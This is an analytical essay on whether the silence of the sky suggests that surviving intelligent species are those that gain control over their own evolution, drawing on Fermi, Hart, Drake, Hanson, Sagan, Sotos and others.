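# Does the silence of the sky show that intelligent species learn to control their own evolution? The "final exam" argument

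## The argument from silence, and the terms it uses

The Milky Way holds about 100 billion stars and is roughly twice as old as the Earth. Nobody has yet found an accepted sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. This absence is "the silence", and people have drawn different conclusions from it, such as that humanity is alone or that astronomers have hardly begun to look.

According to the final exam argument, intelligent species eventually either die out or gain control of their own technology and evolution, so the ones that last are the ones that gained control. This would explain the silence, because dead species send no signals and species in control of themselves can choose to stay at home, whereas species driven by competition supposedly cannot. Most parts of the argument come from an older debate about why no aliens have visited Earth.

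### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi walked to lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. They talked about flying saucers and whether anything could travel faster than light. Later, at the table, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed and understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Jones published letters from the three surviving witnesses in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) and dated the conversation with the help of a magazine cartoon that Konopinski remembered.

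York remembered the most. In his account, Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. The idea that species end too early may therefore go back to Fermi, but the only evidence is York's account, and York was hazy about Fermi's explanations and advised Jones to discount them.

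*The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that aliens exist. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, and Gray would rather name the argument after Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who made it. Gray argues persuasively about the name but slightly oversimplifies Fermi's view, because the paper quotes York's letter from just after the sentence in which Fermi concludes that visitors were overdue.

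Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the Galaxy, as humans settled the Earth. Because they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

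Hart backed this up with numbers. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel, which Hart thought modest. If a species sent expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, and each colony later sent out its own, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the colonists paused between voyages for as long as the voyages took. If aliens are absent only because they have not had time to arrive, the first spacefaring species must have appeared within the last 2 million years, which is about 1/5,000 of the Galaxy's roughly 10-billion-year history.

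Hart's treatment of what he called sociological explanations matters most for the final exam argument. One such explanation is that advanced beings prefer spiritual contemplation to exploring. That might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed at home in a particular year, but cultures change, and a thousand years later they might want to travel. A sociological explanation has to hold for every species, at every stage of its history after it becomes able to travel. The final exam argument is also a sociological explanation, and it does better than contemplation at holding over time, because a species with lasting control over its own evolution will not drift back into expansion by accident. To hold for every surviving species, the argument also needs a reason why species without such control die out.

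### The Drake equation and the Great Filter

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote his equation in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose signals humans could detect:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

The first six factors run from the rate at which suitable stars form to the fraction of civilisations that produce detectable technology. Their product is the number of new detectable civilisations per year. L is the average number of years each stays detectable, and nobody has a good basis for estimating it. The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* compares the calculation to counting the students at a university by multiplying the yearly intake by the length of the course. Drake supposed one new civilisation a year and 10,000 years of detectability, which makes N equal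 to 10,000.

Prantzos (2013) notes in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* that L covers only a civilisation's detectable phase, though people often take it for the whole lifetime. A species that broadcasts for 200 years and then destroys itself contributes 200 years to L, and so does one that broadcasts for 200 years and then lives without detectable signals for 100 million. Even a complete count of signals cannot distinguish the two, and the final exam argument depends on there being species of the second kind.

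The economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and an "explosion" of colonisation. Among the billion trillion stars in the visible past, nothing seems to have completed all nine, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for everything that stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. An early filter is the part before a species reaches humanity's present stage, and a late filter is the part after it.

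The absence of visible alien civilizations fixes the total strength of the filter, so the weaker one part is, the stronger the other must be. If life and intelligence arise easily, the late filter must be severe. Hanson therefore thinks that finding an alien signal would probably be bad news for humanity.

A late filter does not have to involve extinction, though. Hanson's path ends with visible expansion, so a species that stays around one star for a billion years fails to complete it, just as an extinct one does. Hanson roughly estimates a one percent chance of success at the last step, and he counts both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation as failures. A loud civilisation spreads or builds on a scale visible from other stars or galaxies, while a quiet one exists but does nothing visible from afar. In the final exam argument, the late filter consists partly of extinctions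 and partly of quiet civilisations.

### The argument in steps

Uncontrolled evolution is change driven by competition among variants (of genes, cultures or machines) that no one has chosen and no one can stop. With that term the argument runs:

1. Many intelligent species arose, early enough for humans to see signs of them by now.
2. An intelligent species that lasts a long time while its evolution is uncontrolled becomes visible from afar.
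3. None is visible.
4. So each of these species has either ended or taken control of its evolution.
5. Not nearly all of them have ended.
6. So most of them have taken control.

Hart explained the empty sky by rejecting step 1, whereas the final exam argument keeps step 1 and explains the emptiness by what happens to species afterwards. Prantzos sets out the paradox as four premises: humanity is not the only technological civilisation in the Galaxy; it is a typical one; interstellar travel is not too hard for slightly more advanced civilisations, and some have begun to colonise; and colonising the Galaxy is fast compared with the Galaxy's age. If all four are true, other civilisations should be here. A proponent of the final exam argument can accept nearly all of this and deny only that any civilisation has completed a colonisation programme.

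The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the best support for that step comes from Hanson, who does not draw the final exam conclusion. Hanson argues that a species will expand even if only a few of its members want to, because their descendants take the unused places and come to outnumber everyone else. He expects this to continue as long as a society allows its members to hold different views and act on them, so a species whose members have stopped competing with each other could be an exception.

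Step 4 follows from the first three, but step 6 is weaker than it looks. If nine in ten species have ended, then "not nearly all" have ended, on a generous reading, but only one in ten has taken control. Step 6 concludes that "most" have taken control, which requires step 5 to mean that fewer than half have ended. The silence provides no evidence for that, because extinct species and quiet ones look the same from Earth.

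A weaker claim avoids the problem: control decides which species last, however few those are. Control could still be the exam even if only one species in a million passed. Steps 1 to 4 partly support this claim, because they imply that every surviving species has control, but they do not show that control is what saved it. A species might survive for some unrelated reason, such as an unusually safe planet, and acquire control only because it had so much time. And if no species has survived, "all the survivors have control" is true only because there are no survivors. The weaker claim therefore needs an independent account of why species without control die.

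### What counts as control

Control of evolution is the lasting ability of a species, or of its successors, to decide which variants spread, instead of leaving it to competition. It requires much more than genetic engineering. If parents choose their children's genes, some choices will lead to more grandchildren than others, and after enough generations those choices will be everywhere, even though nobody chose that outcome.

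Hanson makes the same point against the hope that intelligence will free itself from "biological imperatives". Living things have always been free to pursue any purpose they liked, and the ones whose purposes led to the most offspring came to dominate. Hanson thinks escaping this process would take global control over reproduction. That implies at least a strong world government that regulates child-bearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas. The government would also have to be undemocratic enough that variation and selection could not return through politics. This resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

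Hanson's list already includes more than biology, and the definition must too. Variants exist in genes, but also in cultures, as beliefs, customs, firms and states, and they would exist in machines able to copy and redesign themselves. If a species froze its genome while its states kept competing, the winning states would still determine its direction. In a 1936 passage reproduced in Stafforini's *history of life*, the geneticist Hermann Muller imagined a long third phase of life's history in which life reshapes its own nature. This power to redesign is narrower than control, which also requires the power to stop other people's redesigns from spreading.

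The definition doesn't require wisdom or kindness, so a tyranny that lasted a billion years would qualify. Machine successors are an awkward case. If machines displace the species that built them and take lasting control for themselves, the builders' history falls under both halves of step 4, because the builders have ended and their successors have control.

### Where the name comes from

The phrase comes from the American designer Buckminster Fuller, who wrote in the introduction to *Critical Path* (1981) that humanity was in "final exam" as to "whether or not it qualifies for continuance in Universe". For Fuller, the exam tested the integrity of each individual, not any political or economic system. He was already using the expression at 81, around 1976, when he told the *Graduate Review*, in its *Interview with R. Buckminster Fuller*, that the human mind was everything and yet muscle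 still controlled human affairs. Fuller (1982) returned to it, writing that the people then living had to pass an exam to graduate into a larger role in the universe. Houle (2021), in *Utopia or Oblivion?*, credits the *Critical Path* sentence to Fuller's 1969 book of that name. But the passage in *Critical Path* looks back on 1969 as a turning point, which makes the later date more likely. Fuller does not infer anything from the absence of aliens in any of these passages.

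"Final exam argument" is best taken as a label for a family of arguments with no single author. Hanson quotes two closely related arguments. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that humans would either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their territorial and aggressive habits, and so become unlikely to practise "aggressive galactic imperialism". Michael Papagiannis held that only civilisations that overcame their drive for material growth would survive, leaving a galaxy of stable and highly ethical ones. In both arguments, civilisations either die or survive quietly, but survival depends on a change of character, not on control of evolution.

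Hanson called such theories closer to wishful thinking than to social science. He objected that even if some crisis weeded out the urge to colonise, selection would bring it back as long as variation continued. The objection is strong, and it shows why the final exam argument needs species to control their own evolution, since a peaceful temperament lasts only if something prevents less peaceful variants from spreading.

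New versions of the argument are still appearing. Rutt's *The Silent Sky and the Test Ahead* connects the silent sky with the question of whether technological intelligence can survive itself. The silence can also support the opposite conclusion. *Planetary Intelligence*, in *Inference*, treats it as perhaps the strongest evidence against the idea that planets develop a mature, long-lasting technological stage.

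### Which steps people dispute

Step 1 has never had much direct support. Many biologists expect intelligent tool-users to be a very rare accident, and Hanson also thinks most of the Great Filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. If they are right, no other intelligent species existed to face the final exam.

Gray objects to step 2 because the colonisation story assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the settled worlds, and that the settled state would persist for millions or billions of years. Any of these assumptions could be false. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts the more basic assumption that the most advanced minds would have a technological civilisation at all.

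Step 3 depends on how thoroughly people have searched. When Gray wrote, surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 GHz of the 1 to 10 GHz radio window usable from the ground, and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 GHz. Searches have since widened, and Centauri Dreams' *Cellular Cosmic Isolation* (2026) mentions one that covered 97 nearby galaxies and detected nothing. Gray's complaint is weaker against Hanson's version of the silence, which concerns stars and galaxies that look untouched and does not depend on anyone sending radio messages. Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, rejects the inference from "not observed" to "not there" as formally invalid. The inference is invalid on its own, but Step 2 is meant to close the gap by giving a reason why long-lived uncontrolled species *would* be observed. A reply to Gray, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), maintains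 that the puzzle remains the central one for SETI, whatever it is called.

Even people who accept the first three steps may doubt that the survivors are as uniform as step 4 requires. Prantzos suggests that once there are more than about 100 independent civilisations, a threshold he admits is arbitrary, social explanations of the silence can hold for some of them but not for most. Hart thought it implausible that all of 10,000 civilisations had destroyed themselves, which supports step 5. But the same doubt applies to the claim that, among 10,000 civilisations, every survivor took control of its own evolution and never lost it.

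## Why a species' survival may depend on mastering its own technology

The final exam argument needs independent support for its claim that controlling its own evolution keeps a species alive, and most of that support comes from an older idea about technology. According to this idea, a species that learns to make powerful tools gains the means to destroy itself, and it survives only if it learns to handle them. Mastering a technology here means keeping the risk that the technology destroys the species very low for as long as the species has it. This requires less than controlling evolution, because a species could manage its weapons and still let competition decide what it becomes.

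### From von Hoerner to Amodei

The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, writing in *Science* in 1961, expected civilisations to be short-lived and thought that the first messages between stars would include advice on avoiding self-destruction. He gave his reasons for expecting short lifetimes in later papers. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, von Hoerner (1973) assumed that weapons become obsolete about every seven years and that each new generation may upset the balance of power between armed states. If each change brings a 10 percent chance of war, the chance that war has broken out passes 50 percent after 46 years.

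He expected other crises too. Populations would outgrow their planets. Over some thousands of years, medicine would let hereditary diseases build up until the species had to breed itself deliberately, and he worried about who would decide which traits to eliminate. Any civilisation that survived these crises "must have developed very efficient means of stabilization", and might be too sober to attempt anything visible from other stars.

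Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, argued that these crises probably happen to emerging civilisations in general, because each follows naturally from what came before. He also fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population figures and found that it reached infinity in 2026. He took this to mean that growth would break off before then, through great effort or great suffering. Growth has since slowed from 2 percent a year when he was writing to less than 1 percent, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people. But birth rates fell mostly without the government regimentation he thought necessary. He thought it necessary because he expected evolution to select against voluntary restraint, as Hanson later argued too. Two generations are too few to refute that argument, but they do show that a species can get through the early part of a crisis without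 his remedy.

In *von Hoerner on SETI*, an interview with Gearhart, von Hoerner said that surviving aliens would be gentle and reasonable, since the badly aggressive ones would have killed each other. He also suspected that rules strict enough to prevent disaster would eliminate curiosity, so that civilisations either destroy themselves or stagnate. But he could not see why there would not be one or two exceptions in a billion cases, which is the same objection Hart raised.

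Carl Sagan was more hopeful in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). He estimated that one technical civilisation arises in the Galaxy every ten years. He considered two extremes, in which a civilisation either destroys itself within about 100 years of becoming able to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts more than 100 million years. Sagan guessed that at least a few percent last that long, which would raise the average lifetime to about 10 million years and the number of living civilisations to about a million.

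Sagan thought that a civilisation which survived its first century would be unlikely to destroy itself later, but gave little argument for this. He added that such a society would "exercise self-selection on its members" to prevent genetic change from leading the species away from technical civilisation, which is already close to controlling its own evolution. In 1966 Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. In an extract on Babelio, Sagan calls himself and Shklovskii "cautious optimists" and estimates that there are perhaps 50,000 to one million more advanced civilisations. If one such civilisation arises every ten years, these numbers imply an average lifetime of 500,000 to 10 million years.

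Sagan called the dangerous period that humanity is now passing through "technological adolescence". In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979), he argued that a single message from space would prove that a species can survive it. A society slightly less advanced than humanity has no radio astronomy, so the sender would almost certainly be far more advanced and would already have survived the dangers. One message would not show that survival is common. Astronomers had examined fewer than 1,000 stars, and Sagan called it premature to infer from the lack of messages that civilisations destroy themselves. The final exam argument borrows his idea of technological adolescence but starts from the silence, which he thought showed very little.

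Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought the idea to a new audience with his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The 20,000-word essay, published on 26 January 2026, warned that AI would test humanity as a species (Kahn, 2026). It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Near the end, Amodei imagines the same story on thousands of worlds. A species learns to use tools, industrialises, survives nuclear weapons if it can, and then faces its "hardest and final challenge" when it builds machines that think.

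Amodei calls this a test because AI is so valuable that people find it very hard to restrain, and because if one company holds back, others will build it almost as fast. In January 2026 he therefore considered it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially. Such competition closely fits the definition of uncontrolled evolution. Yet he expected the outcome to depend on humanity's character and determination, and he thought the odds were good. The other worlds in his essay are imaginary, so they illustrate his argument but are not evidence for it.

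### Sotos's model

None of these authors worked out how quickly self-destruction would thin out a whole population of civilisations. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, did so with a model first circulated in 2017. Suppose that E actors (people, groups or states) are each able to end a civilisation, and that each does so with probability P in any given year. The civilisation ends the first time anyone acts. Its chance of lasting y years is

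$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

Setting this chance to one half gives the half-life, the time by which half of all such civilisations have ended:

$$y_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{E \,\ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.7}{E \times P}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P when P is small.

Sotos puts E for the Earth at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, who control nuclear arsenals. Biotechnology could raise E enormously, because an engineered microbe spreads by itself and needs no heavy industry. Over eight recent years, more than 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques, and almost 180,000 of them published five or more. Few of them could build a civilisation-ending weapon. But Sotos imagines a future in which hospitals employ perhaps a million people to write genetic programs for individual patients and deliver them in viruses.

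With E at one million and P at one in a billion, which Sotos considers optimistic, the yearly risk is one in a thousand and the half-life is about 700 years. After 80 half-lives, or 56,000 years, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left, and the visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars. A risk that hardly anyone would notice in a single lifetime could therefore account for the entire Great Filter.

### What the assumptions do

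The figure of a single survivor among 10²⁴ civilisations depends on the risk staying the same for 80 half-lives. If the risk starts at one in a thousand a year and halves every century, about 87 percent of civilisations never die of it. If it halves only every thousand years, 24 percent still survive. Sagan believed the danger fades after the first century, and if he was right, too many civilisations would survive for the filter to work.

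Risk could also rise. Sotos calculates that if the number of dangerous actors grows by 1 percent a year, a 700-year half-life shrinks to about 210 years. P might rise with E as well. Amodei argues that the people most able to cause mass death have generally not been the ones who most want to, and that AI could give the ability to people who have the motive. Later actors would then be more dangerous than earlier ones. Some real populations lose most of their members early and others lose them in old age, a contrast that *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* borrows from ecology. Civilisations in Sotos's model follow neither pattern, because an old one is exactly as likely to end next year as a new one.

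Defence matters in a similar way, although the model has no separate term for it. Sotos treats a working defence as a reduction in E. If a species needs 100 years to protect itself completely, and faces a one-in-a-thousand risk each year until then, it survives about nine times in ten. If it needs 10,000 years, it survives about once in 22,000. Sotos has good reasons to expect a long wait. There may be a million possible attacks, each needing its own remedy, and a remedy is useless until people have made billions of doses and decided in time to use them. Developing the remedies one after another, at a year each, would leave the species exposed for a million years. The length of the wait depends largely on whether one general defence could stop many attacks.

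The model also assumes that species cannot learn from attacks, because the first one is always fatal and near misses do not change the risk. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper in which each attack kills about half the population. Cooper started with 10 billion people, gave each a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing a deadly agent, and let the population grow by 2 percent a year. With those figures, there would be about a thousand attacks in the first year. The population would fall to a few hundred thousand, where attacks are rare enough for births to make up the losses. Cooper found that extinction took 8,000 years on average, although a species that small probably could not run radio telescopes.

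Other models let civilisations recover. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes how Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible human futures over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times. Hazards, pressure on resources and the type of government determined how the civilisations fared. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* lets a civilisation fall back to a preindustrial or industrial stage and advance again, perhaps several times, before it either dies out or spreads between the stars. Recovery gives a species more attempts, but each time the species must go through the dangerous period again.

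People have learned from at least one technological danger. Many Worlds' *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self Destruct?* (2017) describes how refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons damaged the ozone layer until governments restricted and then banned them. The damage seems at least to have stopped growing. It built up slowly enough for people to notice and respond, but an engineered plague might not give them that time.

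The assumption that all civilisations share the same E and P matters at least as much as these. Sotos argues that letting P vary would only make survival harder. That is true within one civilisation, where a single reckless actor can undo everyone else's restraint, but variation between civilisations makes it more likely that some survive. If one in a hundred has reduced its risk to nearly zero, about 1 percent are still alive after 56,000 years, however badly the rest do. The filter therefore works only if nearly every civilisation fails.

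Colonies would also weaken the argument. If every inhabited planet founded a new colony every 500 years, and each planet still had a one in a thousand chance of dying out each year, a civilisation would have about an even chance of surviving forever. Sotos expects biotechnology to come long before interstellar colonies, which is plausible. He also sets aside rapid colonisation because nobody observes a full galaxy, but his model is supposed to explain why the galaxy is empty.

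### Typical of survivors, rare among species

A low-risk minority can make up most of the species that are around to be found. Suppose that 99 species in every 100 last 200 years and the other lasts 100 million. If species arise at a steady rate, the number of each kind alive at any moment is its birth rate times its average lifetime, as in the Drake equation. The 99 short-lived species last a total of 19,800 years, compared with 100 million for the long-lived one. So about 99.98 percent of the species alive at any moment are long-lived, even though 99 percent of all species ever born failed. In Sagan's 1963 estimate, too, a few percent of civilisations account for nearly all the living ones.

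Mastery can therefore be typical of the species alive now but very rare among all species that ever arose. When von Hoerner said that anyone humanity contacted would have solved humanity's problems, he was describing the species alive now. A new species should estimate its own chances from all species that ever arose, which in this example gives one in a hundred.

Centauri Dreams' *Technosignatures and the Age of Civilizations* (2021) reports a related calculation by Balbi and Ćirković. If signs of technology appear at a steady rate, the share of them detectable today is their average lifetime divided by the age of the Galaxy (about 10 billion years). The share is 1 percent for species that last 100 million years and one in 50 million for those that last 200 years, so even a survey that found every existing species would miss almost all of those that died out early.

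The 99.98 percent figure also depends on species having been arising for a very long time. If the first species appeared only 10,000 years ago, the long-lived ones would not have had time to accumulate and would make up about a third of those alive.

### Whether mastery is what saved them

Even if every old species had mastered its technology, something else might have kept it alive. In Sotos's basic model, no civilisation masters its technology, yet about one in a thousand still exists after 7,000 years. These survivors face the same risk of ending each year as the civilisations that died. They have lasted by luck, so studying them would not reveal how to survive.

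Species at high risk rarely survive for long by luck, however. If only one species in a million is safe and the rest have a 700-year half-life, safe species and lucky survivors are about equally common after 14,000 years. After 21,000 years, the safe species outnumber the lucky ones a thousand to one. A species that has lasted 100 million years almost certainly had a low risk for most of that time.

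Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, gives chance a larger role. He treats survival as a long series of threats that a species either passes or fails, and suggests that survivors become rare through statistics alone, with no special filter. He takes the rate of decline from Lotka's law, which says that the number of researchers who publish n scientific papers falls roughly as 1/n². But threats with fixed, independent odds would not produce that law. If species had an even chance of surviving each threat, only one in 10²⁴ would survive eighty of them, whereas under an inverse-square law it would take a trillion threats to make survivors that rare. If Peacock is right about the law, then, survivors differ from extinct species in more than luck. We would expect such a slow decline if species that passed earlier threats had better odds against later ones, either because they had learned or because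 they were safer from the start.

He also disputes Sagan's idea that the danger passes. An invention that solves one crisis can cause the next, as fossil fuels did. Ronald Wright calls this a "progress trap". On this view, a species must keep passing new exams for as long as it keeps inventing.

A low risk still does not prove mastery, because some species may develop technology slowly. Sagan thought it conceivable that on other worlds planetary governments form before anyone has weapons of mass destruction. Such a species might be no wiser than one that got the weapons first, and would have survived because of the order of events. In Sotos's terms, its defences and institutions would have been ready while E was still close to zero.

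Other species may never develop a technology that gives many individuals the power to destroy their civilisation. Their planet might lack the materials for nuclear weapons, or their biology might be unusually hard to attack. Sotos doubts that such resistant biology is common, because evolution needs some way of passing on information, copying always produces faults, and any intelligent species that wants to live will learn to repair those faults. The same knowledge would let it cause them. This is a good argument for expecting biotechnology on many worlds, but it does not establish that a single individual could use it to end a civilisation on all of them. Vinn would go further, since an intelligent species that never builds a technological civilisation has no such technology to master.

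Mastery is therefore only one route to a long life, but it becomes hard to avoid for species whose technology is powerful, cheap and quick to spread. With a million dangerous actors, a half-life of 100 million years requires each actor's yearly chance of using the technology to be about one in 140 trillion. Good character could not plausibly make that chance so low, so the species would have to take the technology away from nearly everyone or build defences that make it harmless. It would then have to maintain those restrictions or defences for 100 million years while its members, its cultures and perhaps its machines kept changing. Hanson's objection to peaceful temperaments also applies to safeguards, so mastering technology for that long requires control of evolution.

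## Where evolution leads when nobody controls it

The final exam argument holds that an intelligent species that lasts a long time without controlling its evolution will become visible from afar. If that is false, the silence is no evidence of control, because uncontrolled species could be living unseen all over the Galaxy. The main reason to believe the claim is that natural selection seems to favour whoever spreads. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Kristian Rönn also starts from natural selection but concludes nearly the opposite, that competition for short-term advantage tends to destroy life before it can spread.

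### The selection argument

Selection works on any population whose members differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. Groups of settlers could meet all these conditions. Some groups would be more eager than others to move to new stars, and their children would tend to grow up with the same outlook. A group that occupies ten star systems has room for more descendants than a group that stays in one, so the groups more eager to move would eventually outnumber the rest.

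Suppose that expansionists start as one person in a million and that their numbers grow 0.1 percent a year faster than everyone else's. After t years, the ratio of expansionists to others is

$$10^{-6} \times 1.001^{t}$$

which reaches one after about 13,800 years. After another 13,800 years, expansionists outnumber the rest by a million to one. Starting with one in a billion delays the crossover only to about 20,700 years. Cutting the advantage to 0.001 percent a year delays it to 1.4 million years, which is still only about 1/7,000 of the Galaxy's age.

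The weak point in this argument is whether descendants keep the expansionist outlook. If one expansionist in a thousand lost it each year, the loss would cancel the whole advantage and expansionists would stay rare. For such a slight advantage to matter, the outlook has to last well over 1,000 years in a typical line of descent. With an advantage of 1 percent a year, it only has to last more than a century. Hart objected to stay-at-home explanations because cultures change, but cultural change also makes it harder for a small advantage in spreading to build up.

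Space also limits growth. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that colonisation cannot stay exponential, because every colony takes up room. If the population of one full star system grew by 0.1 percent a year, after about 18,000 years it would need more stars than ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have reached. From then on, only lineages near the frontier would have room to grow.

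How much of this happens depends on whether anyone stops it. Hanson (2008) notes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but that larger groups compete with little coordination. Biologists can predict behaviour from selection because of this lack of coordination, and the same method would work for star-faring descendants who coordinated as little.

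### What a frontier selects for

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what such competition would produce. Ships, which he calls seeds, land at "oases" such as stars, grow colonies there and launch more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act as they please, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found at the frontier is

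$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C \times A}$$

where R(s) is what the colony can spend on seeds after growing for s years, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If G is greater than one, the colony could launch earlier or aim further away, and its descendants would still replace themselves while pulling ahead of their neighbours. Some lineage eventually does this, so the frontier speeds up until G falls to one. A colony might then launch a million seeds and expect to lose all but one. Only traits that help a lineage keep up survive at the front. A happy or stable society doesn't help it keep up unless it also makes the ships faster or tougher.

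If the risk per light-year is constant, a million seeds tough enough to penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion plain ones. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) compares self-replicating probes to r-selected species, which produce many offspring quickly. Hanson's calculation suggests that a frontier might instead favour fewer offspring that each take far more resources to produce.

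The model's most awkward result for the final exam argument is that space behind the frontier could look uncolonized. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, and slow projects such as enclosing a star are not worth the time, so most starlight and gas goes unused and a few star systems remain untouched. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light. His model is consistent with this even if colonists passed through long ago. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Astronomers should be able to see a "wall" of activity where colonization is still under way, but it could be very far away.

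Uncontrolled expansion might therefore leave a quiet sky behind it, at least for a while. Hanson admits that he largely neglected slower waves of colonists with different tastes. A wave at half the speed of the first would fill only an eighth of the volume at any given time, but it would eventually reach each place and could use the starlight that the first wave left unused. Unless something prevents new variants from arising, I see little reason for so much energy to go unused for billions of years.

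*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reaches a similar prediction from a different argument. It suggests that civilisations that last long enough to build self-sustaining machine industry in space may then spread in forms that are hard to observe.

### How little expansion might cost

Selection can favour travel between galaxies only if such travel is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, tried to show that a species able to settle other stars could also reach other galaxies. Their probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build larger things, along with a rocket to slow it down on arrival. A fixed launcher in the home system accelerates the probe, so it needs no fuel for departure. Solar collectors around the Sun power the launcher, and the calculation allows for energy losses in the collectors and the launcher.

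| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These times cover at least two probes for every reachable galaxy, and 40 for each at the highest speed. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, depending on the rocket.

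Machines would build the collectors from Mercury's rock and metal, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels and using the power from each new collector to dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that they would finish in 31 years, which looks far too fast. They assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and if most of the rest left Mercury's surface as heat, the surface would become hotter than the Sun's. Spreading the work over 100,000 years would keep the surface near 1,000 kelvin, and the delay hardly matters on a cosmic scale.

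Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions. In their formula, the number of probes needed grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. Ten times as much dust would raise the requirement at 99 percent of light speed from about 30 probes per galaxy to some 700 trillion. At half of light speed, the formula gives at most about 1,000 per galaxy, for which the collectors would need less than two weeks. The slow version of the plan is therefore much less sensitive to the dust assumption than the fast one.

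If such journeys are possible, any explanation of the silence must cover far more than the Milky Way. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 99 percent of light speed, and if they had set out five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million. Every species in those galaxies that could have launched probes must either not have done so or have sent probes that nobody here has noticed.

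Easy travel also weakens Hanson's argument. His selection effect depends on many generations of short hops, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their targets and could settle nearly every reachable star in two or three generations. A founding culture could keep its values over so few generations, and it could also expand discreetly. *Space races* adds that internal competition might still change how such colonists behave. But even without selection at the frontier, one group at home that wants to go is enough to get the first probes launched. Armstrong and Sandberg list several that might, including religious groups, people fleeing a dominant power, and people who want to fill the universe with happy lives.

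### Rönn's rival prediction

Under natural selection, a mutation spreads if it gives its carriers more offspring now, even if it later ruins the whole population. Rönn describes a mathematical model by the ecologists Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams in which prey become so cautious about predators that they spend too little time feeding and breeding, and die out. Something similar happens in a real species, the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. It forms colonies that share resources when food runs short, and freeloaders can multiply inside a colony until it collapses.

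Rönn extends this pattern to whole planets in his fragility of life hypothesis. About 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen, which poisoned many other organisms. Rönn lists five later disasters that living things may have helped cause, for example by cooling the climate or removing oxygen from the sea. He sees the same process in modern arms races, where each state has to keep up with its rivals even if the competition endangers them all.

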